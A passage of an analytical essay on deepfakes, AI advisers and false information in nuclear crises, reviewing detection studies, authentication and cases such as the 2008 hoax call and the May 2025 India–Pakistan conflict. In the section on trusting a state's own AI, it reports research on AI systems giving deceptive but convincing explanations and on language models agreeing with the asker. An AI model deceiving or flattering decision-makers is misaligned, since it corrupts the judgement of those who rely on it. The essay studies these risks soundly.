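| **They are common** | Puts it at 85% when it should be 18% | Puts it at 18%, correctly |

In the top right-hand case, the recording is probably genuine, but the president mostly dismisses it. An adversary could cause this by flooding intelligence agencies with crude forgeries before giving a real order. The forgeries could serve their purpose without fooling anyone, by raising the president's estimate of how common forgery is. If that estimate reached 50%, the president would think a recording just as likely to appear without an order as with one, and would learn nothing from it.

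### Can people spot a deepfake?

People now miss about half of the best fake videos. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 fake clips of a single person speaking in public, using seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged a sample of these along with real clips and older kinds of fake. They correctly identified 52.6% of the new fakes, 70% to 75% of the older kinds and 76.0% of the real clips.

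A viewer's opinion is therefore weak evidence of whether a video is real. If half of all videos were fake, a clip that one of these volunteers judged real would have only a 62% chance of being real. If one in ten were fake, about four out of five clips that a volunteer called fake would be genuine.

Detection rates varied widely between generators. Volunteers caught about three-quarters of the fakes from two commercial systems, but only 25% of those from one open-source system, which had started from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24% of the real clips fake, so they apparently couldn't distinguish that system's output from real footage.

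In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. The clips were silent and five seconds long, which made the task harder. Participants were as confident about the fakes as about the real videos, although they were wrong about the fakes more often, so their confidence was poorly calibrated. An official who feels sure that a video is genuine may therefore have little reason to be.

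Newer fakes can be easier to spot than older ones. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well 524 people could spot fake faces in still images. When people saw one image at a time, their accuracy was about 57% with a generator from 2020, 89% with one from 2024 and 78% with GPT-5's image generator. The newer images often looked too polished, which untrained people noticed more easily than small flaws in skin texture.

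Training helped in most cases, and the gains lasted at least five months. However, general training on how to spot fakes also made participants in three of the five generator groups more likely to call real photographs fake. Training on the flaws of the particular generator didn't have this effect, but an intelligence agency usually won't know which generator a forger used.

Voices are also easy to fake. In experiments reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners thought a cloned voice belonged to the real speaker about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people could do better than chance with both faces and voices, but that skill with one doesn't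 carry over to the other. An analyst who is good at spotting fake video may therefore be no help in judging whether an intercepted phone call is real.

A deepfake can influence people even when they have been told it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of a fictional official admitting that he took a bribe. In one experiment, participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 among those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those told beforehand that it was fake, and −0.29 among those who saw a version in which noise made the confession inaudible. More than a third of the video's effect therefore remained despite the warning. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and some participants may have treated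 the video as part of the fictional story. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also made people less convinced by a genuine version of the video, lowering the average from 2.18 to 1.49.

### Does software do better?

Detection software works well on the kinds of fake it was trained on but often fails on new ones. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored 76% to 94% on an established test and 44% to 70% on the new videos.

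Retraining can repair some of this. When the researchers retrained the best detector on videos from one of the new generators, its average score rose from 76% to 82% on kinds of scene it hadn't trained on. Its score exceeded 93% on three of the four commercial generators but stayed at 70% on the fourth. When they retrained it on videos from a different generator instead, the average fell to 72%. A government that keeps its detectors up to date will catch more fakes, but it can't know in advance how well they will work against a generator that an adversary has kept secret.

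People and software also make different mistakes. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, found that software did better on still images of faces and people did better on videos. The open-source system that fooled the volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' study was among the easier ones for software to detect, and three detectors scored 80% to 84% on it. An agency would probably catch more fakes by using both people and software than by using either alone, but it would need a rule for what to do when they disagree.

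### How far this applies to officials

These experiments mostly tested students and members of the public, who had only the image or sound to judge by. An intelligence agency can examine a recording for longer than five seconds. It can also check how the recording was obtained, who could have tampered with it, and whether satellite pictures show trucks at the warhead depot. The laboratory figures therefore probably understate how accurate a well-equipped government's final judgement would be, though they may be about right for an official's first impression of a clip on a phone.

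Ordinary people also rely on context, but not always well. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan's civil war, found that people judged recordings by their source and by politics, and rarely by technical signs. Checking the source is good practice, but officials can make the mistake of judging a recording by whether it suits their own side as easily as anyone else.

Knowing the speaker may also help leaders detect a fake voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone that fools strangers may not fool people who know the voice well. A president might notice something wrong in a fake call from a close ally, but is unlikely to know an enemy general's voice.

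Officials also face problems that the volunteers didn't. A state could spend months perfecting one forgery for one target, whereas the researchers produced clips in bulk. Secret recordings are often of poor quality, which can make people doubt genuine ones. In the experiments in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), people found a real educational video less credible with a ghostly double image added, although the words were the same. Conversely, a classified label can make weak material look strong, as happened with the report on the Chinese ship's cargo.

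### The liar's dividend

Once people know that recordings can be faked, anyone caught on a real one can call it a fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of evidence in international criminal trials, gives the example of a commander who is shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the audio. It points out that such a claim can be useful even if the judges reject it. In a nuclear crisis, a false claim might succeed by creating doubt for only a few hours.

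The main experiments in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) found that when politicians falsely called a real scandal misinformation, the tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The paper reports five studies with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving an American politician, and some then saw a response written by the researchers. In the first study, about 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician. This fell to between 32% and 34% among those who saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation.

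Two of the studies also used video. In both, claims that nobody can tell what is real any more didn't help the politician. Claims that blamed political opponents had no clear effect in 2021 but increased support in late 2022. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, but an election had also just taken place, so it isn't clear which change mattered. The same researchers warned in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (2024) that false claims might work better as awareness of deepfakes grows.

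A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. Half then read an apology, and half read a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology. They were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

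This doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong. Schiff and colleagues compared claims that a video was fake with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology, which admits the offence and may have lowered the rating by itself. In the Grohmann study, greater doubt about the video explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Similarly, Schiff and colleagues found that support for politicians rose without a consistent fall in belief that the scandal was true. People may reward a politician for fighting back even if they believe the accusation.

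Nuclear decisions depend more on whether people believe the evidence than on whether they like the person denying it, and these experiments offer less support for a large effect on belief. They also concerned embarrassing behaviour by politicians, not threats of war. A government that intercepted a genuine order would know how it got the recording, so a denial from the other side should hardly affect its judgement of whether the order was real. The denial would do more damage among allies and the public, who can't see the secret evidence. In 1962, the United States showed the United Nations photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. If it did so today, it might have to reveal much more about its sources to persuade people that AI hadn't produced the pictures.

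### Trusting a state's own AI

An AI adviser can also mislead a leader by giving a wrong answer, even if nobody built it to deceive. The leader has to decide how much weight to give the answer, and automation bias may lead them to trust it too much.

As with warning software, leaders often can't see how the system reached its answer. In the older, rule-based military software that Horowitz and colleagues describe, engineers can trace an output to the rule that produced it, but a language model has no such rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and they acknowledge that they don't know where AI escalation comes from.

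Leaders can't rely on an AI system's explanation to judge whether its answer is right, because explanations for wrong answers can be persuasive too. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants judged news headlines and trivia with the help of AI explanations, some of which argued for false answers. One supported a false headline that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. Participants found the deceptive explanations more convincing than the honest ones.

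Precise numbers can also give a false sense of reliability. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on AI and the use of nuclear weapons, opens with a fictional AI adviser called Prometheus, which recommends a demonstration strike with a nuclear weapon and puts the risk of escalation at 14.2%. Someone would have to observe well over a hundred such strikes to tell whether the true risk was nearer 14% or 20%, and there have been none. The essay sensibly recommends transparency, training and "healthy scepticism", but doesn't say how sceptical to be. When there is no track record, a president would do better to treat a figure like 14.2% as an opinion and ask what assumptions produced it.

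Language models also tend to agree with the person asking. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that an adversary is about to attack, and asks an AI adviser whether an attack is coming. If the adviser answers yes in 90% of cases where one is coming and 10% of cases where it isn't, a yes should raise the president's estimate to 90%. But if the president's wording reveals a suspicion, and the adviser therefore answers yes in 60% of cases where no attack is coming, while the 90% rate stays the same, a yes should raise the estimate only to 60%. The president will probably still treat it as strong confirmation. Staff could check for this by asking the question twice, once as if they expected an attack and once as if they didn't. If the answer changes with the wording, it is weak evidence of what the adversary will do.

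### The Carnegie exercise on Taiwan

Too little trust in AI is also a problem, because checking its advice takes time. In 2024, Chivvis and Kavanagh ran a discussion of an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with experts on technology and the region at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. No national leaders took part. The event has been reported as a war game in which players delayed decisions to question an AI, but *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes it as a discussion and doesn't report measuring any delay.

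The organisers offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow decisions down, because people would have to assess the reliability of one more source of advice. The group also considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if officials doubted the video, public anger could push them towards a tougher response before anyone had proved it was fake.

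Officials may also defer too much to AI. One expert in the discussion compared having an AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, since junior people might not dare to disagree with it. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the best-funded department would probably build the best system. If that were the Defense Department, the AI's advice might lean towards military options, and other departments would find it hard to challenge.

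The Carnegie experts' caution is consistent with Tao's experiment. The experts faced a system that was new to them, while the people in the experiment who were most likely to follow the AI's advice had already seen it succeed.

Whether delay is harmful depends on the decision. During a blockade that lasts for weeks, spending an hour examining a recommendation does little harm and may prevent a disaster. A president with seven minutes to respond to a missile alarm couldn't examine the recommendation at all, so officials would have to decide in peacetime how much weight to give the system's recommendations.

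### What authentication can prove

Technical checks can completely settle only narrow questions about trust. To create a digital signature, the sender's software combines a short mathematical fingerprint of the message with a secret key. The receiver's software then tests the signature with a matching public key, and the test fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the right person held the key. An attacker could also record a genuine order and send it again later, unless the message includes a time or serial number.

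A signature also doesn't show that the message is true. If NORAD had signed its messages in 1980 after the faulty circuit altered them, every signature would have been valid. Authentication wouldn't have stopped the errors about the Chinese ship or the school at Minab either, because the report on the ship did come from an American analyst and the outdated entry for the school was in the American database.

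Provenance marks apply a similar idea to pictures and video. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's creation date, device and later edits. The record can show that nobody has altered the file since a particular camera produced it, but the camera may have filmed an actor, or a screen showing a deepfake. Some AI generators also add hidden marks to their output, and finding one is good evidence that a video is synthetic. A video without a mark may still be synthetic, because a forger can remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one.

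These methods work best between parties who want to be believed, such as two governments on a hotline. They help much less with secret intelligence, because an enemy general won't sign a private conversation so that eavesdroppers can verify it.

A missing signature is stronger evidence that a message is fake if the supposed sender usually signs its messages. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that a video of a foreign leader is genuine, then learns that it has no signature. If that leader's government signs 95% of its real videos, the chance falls to about 5%. If it signs only half of them, the chance falls to 33%. A government that signed nearly everything would make its leader much harder to impersonate. But it could also leave a real threat unsigned on purpose, so that the adversary would hear it and the government could later call it a fake.

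## Has false information ever moved a nuclear crisis?

False information has put a nuclear-armed country's air force on high alert at least once, after a hoax phone call made without AI. No public evidence shows that a fake has ever led a leader to order the use of nuclear weapons. Both statements cover lies, forgeries and mistaken reports, but not the sensor false alarms described earlier.

### How a falsehood could reach a leader

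A fake can reach a leader's own phone without any staff member seeing it first. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Dumbacher notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and that policymakers may believe their own eyes and devices over an intelligence assessment. Phone calls are also a risk. A Russian prankster posing as the UN secretary-general got through to Poland's president, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*. The institute counts this as a deepfake, but a good mimic can do the same without AI.

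A fake can also deceive an adviser, and a leader is more likely to believe it when the adviser repeats it. According to Alabama Daily News, in the summer of 2025 someone used AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and tried to contact foreign ministers, a US senator and a governor by text, voicemail and the messaging app Signal.

False information can put public pressure on leaders who don't believe it themselves. If voters believe a fake video of an atrocity, a leader who knows it is fake may still feel pushed to retaliate. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) quotes researchers who think disinformation campaigns aim to "compel both governments to adopt increasingly belligerent stances". This is a claim about the campaigns' purpose, which is easier to establish than their effect.

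Fakes can also enter intelligence reports. When a warning arrives, Dumbacher writes, American officials may check satellite data and look for context in foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, argues in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 2026) that language models let far more people produce false content, with less skill and in enormous quantities. In a passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), he says analysts would have to treat many plausible but false leads as potentially meaningful.

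Suppose analysts receive 50 leads a day, ten of them important, and have time to check all 50 but no more. An adversary then adds 200 plausible fakes a day. If the analysts can't tell which leads deserve attention, they will check 50 of the 250 and on average reach only two of the ten important ones, even if they correctly reject every fake they check.

Finally, AI tools that summarise open sources may repeat a fake's content without showing the original. An analyst who would reject a clumsy fake video might accept a summary citing several reports of a mobilisation. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in and around nuclear command systems may create false confidence in the information leaders receive.

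The same fake can reach a president by several of these routes at once. If he sees it on his phone, hears about it in conversation and reads about it in an intelligence summary, he may mistake it for reports from three separate sources.

### Lin's and Dumbacher's scenarios

Lin's essay describes three hypothetical crises: a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In these scenarios, AI shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals that nuclear states send each other (Drollette, 2026, *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*). The NATO scenario has a partial precedent in Able Archer 83, a real exercise during which Soviet commanders raised the alert level of some aircraft.

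Drollette finds the scenarios chilling because they are so specific. But each added detail makes a scenario less likely, even as it makes it more vivid. If a scenario needs six things to happen and each has an even chance, the chance of all six is under 2%. Many other sequences could lead to the same disaster, so the total risk is higher than that of any one scenario, but the scenarios can't show how much higher.

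Lin also claims that synthetic content now often has more impact on early assessments and crisis briefings than traditional intelligence does. The public record doesn't show that this happens often. Fakes have deceived officials and news editors, but there is no well-documented case of a government setting aside its own intelligence because of an AI-made fake.

Dumbacher's most extreme scenario is a deepfake that convinces a leader that an adversary's first strike is under way. This would be hard to do in the United States, because satellites would show no launches. She also imagines an American leader who watches a deepfake and then mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on US allies. These mistakes are more plausible because the military activity would be real, as it was in the Soviet missile exercise of March 1980, and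 only the context would have to be false.

### The hoax call of 2008

On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Zardari believed him. Reuters reported that Pakistan's air force spent the next 24 hours on "highest alert". Pakistani officials said the air force also scrambled fighter jets, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*.

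The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the call, and he told her he hadn't. She was still worried enough about war to cut short a trip to Europe and visit both capitals a few days later.

A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani jail who had a secret mobile phone. Unnamed investigators told Dawn that he had first phoned Mukherjee's office pretending to be Zardari. The operator started checking his identity and told him that the minister would call back. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him. He did get through to Zardari, Pakistan's president.

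The checks also added to the confusion. Pakistan's information minister insisted that the threat had come from a verified number at India's foreign ministry (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *India dismisses hoax call claim*, 2008). Dawn's investigators concluded that the ministry had called to check on the man posing as Zardari, and that the threats came from a British SIM card. On 1 December an Indian official wrongly told American diplomats that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari, and corrected herself two days later. The American ambassador suspected that talking points prepared in case Zardari called had misled her.

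In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, Mukherjee (2008) accused people in Pakistan of using the episode to divert attention from the terrorist group behind the Mumbai attack. Some of the later publicity may have had that purpose, but the alert began before the public knew about the call. The reports describe an alert of the air force, not of nuclear weapons. But some Pakistani aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, so Indian officials might have found the alert hard to interpret.

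The hoax worked because a Pakistani president would have expected an Indian threat two days after the Mumbai attack. A cloned voice might make such a call more convincing today, but verifying the caller through a known number would stop it just as well.

### Four fakes that soon collapsed

Other well-known fakes had smaller effects. Dumbacher cites the two deepfakes of presidents in the table.

| What was false | Made with AI? | Who believed it, and what they did | What stopped it |
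|---|---|---|---|
| A website's story in December 2016 that Israel's defence minister had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria | No | Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too | Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious |
| A video in March 2022 of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms | Yes | Many people shared it, but there were no reports of units surrendering | Zelensky posted a real video denying it |
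| An image in May 2023 of an explosion near the Pentagon | Probably | Social media accounts and some news outlets repeated it, and US share prices dipped for a few minutes | The local fire department and the Pentagon's police said there had been no explosion |
| A broadcast in June 2023 of Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declaring full mobilisation | Yes | Some people in Russia's border regions believed it | The Kremlin said that hackers had broadcast it |

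Of the four stories, only the 2016 one drew a nuclear warning from a minister, and it was the crudest. It named Moshe Ya'alon as Israel's defence minister, though he had left the post seven months earlier. Asif's staff could have found the mistake with a quick search. There is no sign that Pakistan moved any forces in response.

Each fake lost credibility because someone who knew the truth could deny it and be believed. Ukraine's government had also warned the public two weeks earlier to expect a fake surrender video. Denial would work less well against a forged order to prepare nuclear weapons, because the adversary would deny a real order too. Denial is also slow by nuclear standards. Traders reacted to the supposed explosion before officials had corrected the story, even though the building was in full view of a capital city.

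### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims

On 23 October 2022 Russian officials began claiming that Ukraine was about to use a dirty bomb and blame Russia. A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* (Bunn, 2022) points out that there was never any evidence for the claim.

CSIS's *Six Days in October* gives a day-by-day account. Russia's defence minister phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts on the first day. On the second, the head of Russia's radiological defence forces said Russian troops were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. On the fourth, Putin repeated the claim and oversaw Russia's annual nuclear exercise. The urgent warnings stopped abruptly after 28 October.

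The United States, Britain and France quickly rejected the claim as "transparently false", but it still alarmed them because a government planning to use a nuclear weapon might first invent an excuse. Western leaders already knew of intercepted conversations within the Russian military about nuclear use, and Ukraine's advance was threatening to trap about 25,000 Russian troops west of the Dnipro river.

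A lie can affect a crisis even if its target doesn't believe it, because the lie is evidence about what the liar plans to do. Suppose officials put the chance that Russia was preparing a nuclear strike at 5%, and thought Russia was four times as likely to make such a claim if it was preparing a strike as if it was not. The claim would raise their estimate to about 17%. If Russia was equally likely to make the claim either way, the estimate should stay at 5%.

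CSIS lists five possible reasons for the claims: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, sincere fear of a Ukrainian dirty bomb, a message to the Russian public, and distraction. It considers preparation and sincere fear among the better supported. The case for a veiled threat is weaker, because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of its nuclear forces. President Biden said publicly that he didn't know whether Russia was planning a false-flag operation, an attack staged to put the blame on Ukraine.

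If Russian leaders sincerely believed the claim, they had themselves been misled, perhaps by bad intelligence, and a Western show of force might have confirmed their fears. The United States responded almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy. American officials later said that pressure from India and China had helped deter Putin from using nuclear weapons. Russia also completed its retreat from the city of Kherson in November, which ended the danger to its trapped troops.

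AI's part in this is unclear. Drollette, summarising an essay by Polina Sinovets, says that Putin used deepfakes along with other disinformation. CSIS's chronology lists phone calls, speeches, briefings and a letter to the United Nations, but no deepfakes. The claims got the West's attention because senior officials made them in person, and a forgery could not have had the same effect. Sinovets thinks the world came very close to a second Cuban missile crisis, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). CSIS agrees that the episode may have been America's most dangerous nuclear crisis in decades, but says that Russia's intentions cannot be determined from public sources.

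### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is the best test so far of whether AI-made falsehoods can drive nuclear powers to escalate. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on 7 May, and the two countries fought with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. Fewer than 200 people died, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), which describes the amount of false information in social and traditional media as exceptional.

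Much of the false information did not require AI. On 7 May the Indian channel Aaj Tak showed what it said were Indian missile strikes on the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) traces the footage to an October 2023 report about Israeli air strikes on Gaza. Indian news programmes also announced that India had captured the port of Karachi and the city of Lahore, according to *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war*. Other supposed battle footage came from video games.

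People also used AI to fabricate statements by people in authority. One deepfake showed the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. The channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of it and the Times of India reported it as fact on 8 May, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video*. The forensic expert Hany Farid confirmed to Chatterjee (2025) that it was fake, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*. Neog's *A Live-Streamed Crisis* mentions fabricated videos of India's prime minister and foreign minister apologising to Pakistan, and a fabricated recording of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat.

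At least one senior official repeated a fake news story after the fighting had ended. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistan Air Force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* found that the newspaper had published no such article and that the page appeared to be AI-generated. According to Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online*, the Telegraph confirmed that the headline wasn't in its archives. Dar was boasting about a battle that was already over, so the incident is evidence of careless checking but doesn't show that a fake influenced a military decision.

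Ordinary people did act on false reports, or nearly did. Neog, who directs a security think tank in India, describes a friend in the city of Jammu texting her in a panic during a blackout, while local WhatsApp groups urged people to stock up because of food and fuel shortages that did not exist.

The two governments seem to have been much less affected. The Stimson Center concludes that both tried to control escalation and made fewer open nuclear signals than in many earlier crises. Each side's choices sometimes surprised the other, which probably saw some of them as escalation instead of a proportionate response, but these surprises came from real attacks. Neog found no evidence that either government had lost control of information, although official fact-checking was much slower than the spread of fakes.

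Unlike the public, the governments could check many of the most popular fakes against what they already knew. Pakistan's leaders knew whether they still held Karachi and whether their spokesman had admitted losing two jets. A forgery showing the other side arming nuclear missiles would have been much harder to dismiss.

One fake of this kind may have circulated. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) claims that after India struck the Nur Khan air base on 10 May, people widely shared fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. This would be the most dangerous fake of the conflict, but an opinion article is weak evidence that the recording spread widely or that any official in India heard it.

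False claims of success may even have made it easier for the two governments to stop fighting. Both declared victory, and a public that believes its side has won has less reason to demand more strikes. This is speculation, as is the more common assumption that wartime falsehoods always push governments towards escalation. American diplomacy played a major part in ending the fighting, especially in its last hours.

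### The 2026 war with Iran

AI Frontiers includes the Iran war among recent conflicts in which both sides tried to make false information go viral, but it doesn't identify a deepfake that changed a military decision. The clearest case from that war of a falsehood moving one nuclear power's forces against another was the chatbot's mistaken report about the Chinese ship's cargo.

If the account is accurate, an honest mistake with an AI tool reached further into a nuclear power's military than any known deepfake has, although boarding one ship would have been far from nuclear war.

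### What experts feared in 2021

Experts were already worried about false information before most of these cases occurred. In *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, Favaro (2021) asked specialists from several disciplines to score ten technologies that might affect a crisis between Britain and another nuclear power over the following decade. The list included deepfakes, hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons, swarming robots and AI-powered cyber operations. The specialists answered 14 questions about each technology, including whether it would increase disinformation or help a state carry out a disarming first strike, and what might prevent Britain from adopting it.

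Favaro then used machine learning to sort the technologies by their scores into four clusters: those that distort information, those that compress the time for decisions, those that could thwart a nuclear attack, and those that give leaders better data about the situation. The distorting technologies ranked as the most worrying because the experts expected them to have a large effect and be easy to put into use. This cluster included jamming and faking satellite signals as well as deepfakes, so its ranking doesn't reflect concern about deepfakes alone.

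Scores like these make it possible to compare very different technologies, and they record what informed people feared at the time. They don't measure how likely a disaster is. Favaro acknowledges that experts can be influenced by hype and that the study left out future countermeasures. The scores also reflect how easily Britain, rather than its adversaries, could adopt each technology, although Britain would have more to fear from an adversary's deepfakes than from its own. And they concern the risk of making an existing crisis worse, so they are little evidence of whether a fake could start one.

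The experts were right that fakes would be easy to make and would appear in crises between nuclear powers. There has been less evidence for their prediction that fakes would have a large effect on escalation.

### How strong is the sceptics' case?

Sceptics have a good case that fakes are a minor nuclear danger. Warnings of attack reach leaders over dedicated links, not social media, and a forger would have to produce false satellite and radar data that matched and also convinced human analysts. Leaders also have a very strong reason to check, since a mistake could destroy their own country. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on earlier work finding that a shared fear of nuclear war has helped India and Pakistan step back from past crises. In May 2025 an exceptional amount of false information spread while the two countries were fighting, but as far as outsiders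 can tell, neither came close to using nuclear weapons.

The sceptics' best evidence is that no known fake has prompted a nuclear order. The record is complete for orders that a military carried out, because nobody could hide a nuclear attack, but it is much less complete for near misses. The world learned of the 2008 call because a newspaper reported it, and many details emerged only from leaked American cables. If a government ordered an alert because of a fake and then quietly cancelled it, the episode might stay secret for decades.

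The record is also too short to show that the risk is low. Suppose there have been 20 serious crises in which false information could have reached the leaders of a nuclear state, and none led to nuclear use. Even if the true risk were 14% per crisis, there would still be a 5% chance that all 20 would end without nuclear use. If only three of those crises have happened since convincing deepfakes became easy to make, there would be the same chance of all three ending safely even if the risk were 63% per crisis. The real risk is almost certainly far lower, but the reasons for thinking so are the checks and caution that the sceptics describe.

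False information can also have slower effects than triggering a launch order. In the 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles. AI Frontiers argues that these beliefs contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, though no single false report caused it. A stream of fakes could similarly make two governments more hostile over several years, and nobody would be able to trace the hostility to any one of them.

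A June 2026 article in AI Frontiers accepts part of the sceptics' case, that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. It argues that AI systems are too easy to manipulate, that there is no data from nuclear wars to train them on, and that US law calls for a human in the loop. Above all, it argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's military had published, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, since a military would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

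According to AI Frontiers, the danger is that AI will mislead the humans who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It says that AI-made deceptions have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. The AI-generated images that American and Pakistani leaders have shared are weak evidence for this, because a politician may share an image without believing it or caring whether it is real.

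AI Frontiers also says that leaders would never blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That may be true when they know the advice comes from an AI, but the commanders who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship thought they were acting on an ordinary intelligence report.

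## Which measures protect these conditions, and what do they cost?

Almost every measure that protects one of the five conditions weakens another or gives up a military advantage. Checking a source, for example, takes time. In Blair's timetable for a Russian missile attack, a president who waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning could have only two minutes left to deliberate. But if the president has already ruled out launching before warheads land, he or she loses nothing by waiting for the radar.

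Watching an adversary closely can leave its leaders less time to decide. American leaders would understand China better if they could follow its mobile missile launchers at all times, but China would be more afraid, because the same data would help American forces destroy the launchers. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, warned in a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association that such tracking could increase the incentive to strike first.

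Precise red lines are harder to cross by accident, but they also show an adversary how far it can go. A government can reduce this risk by being precise about a few especially dangerous mistakes and vague about the rest. For instance, it could announce that it would treat an attack on its early-warning satellites as the possible start of a nuclear attack, without saying how it would respond. An adversary might still conclude that it was free to attack any satellite not covered by the announcement.

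If a government published which of its warning tools use AI and how often they err, other states would have less reason to assume the worst, but an adversary would also learn which tools to attack. If the government kept this secret, other states might believe it was reducing human oversight of its nuclear forces, and Shanahan thinks that belief alone could be destabilising.

### Waiting until warheads have landed

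Giving up launch on warning protects a leader's time better than faster software can. Without that option, the leader doesn't have to decide before impact, and can wait for better evidence and find out what the attack hit.

The launch threshold shows when a rule against launching on warning is better than launching on every convincing alarm. A state that follows the rule loses B, the value of the missiles it could have saved, in each real attack. If it launches on every convincing alarm instead, it suffers C, the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, each time such an alarm is false. If C is 100 and B is 1, the rule is better unless real attacks outnumber convincing false alarms by more than 100 to 1. If B is 25, the ratio falls to 4 to 1. So far there have been several frightening false alarms and no real attacks.

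Britain already carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines and keeps at least one of them at sea. Neither Britain nor France has silos that an attack could destroy. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning of an attack. China long planned to retaliate only after an attack, but the Pentagon has reported that China is building silos and a warning system that would let it launch before an attack lands.

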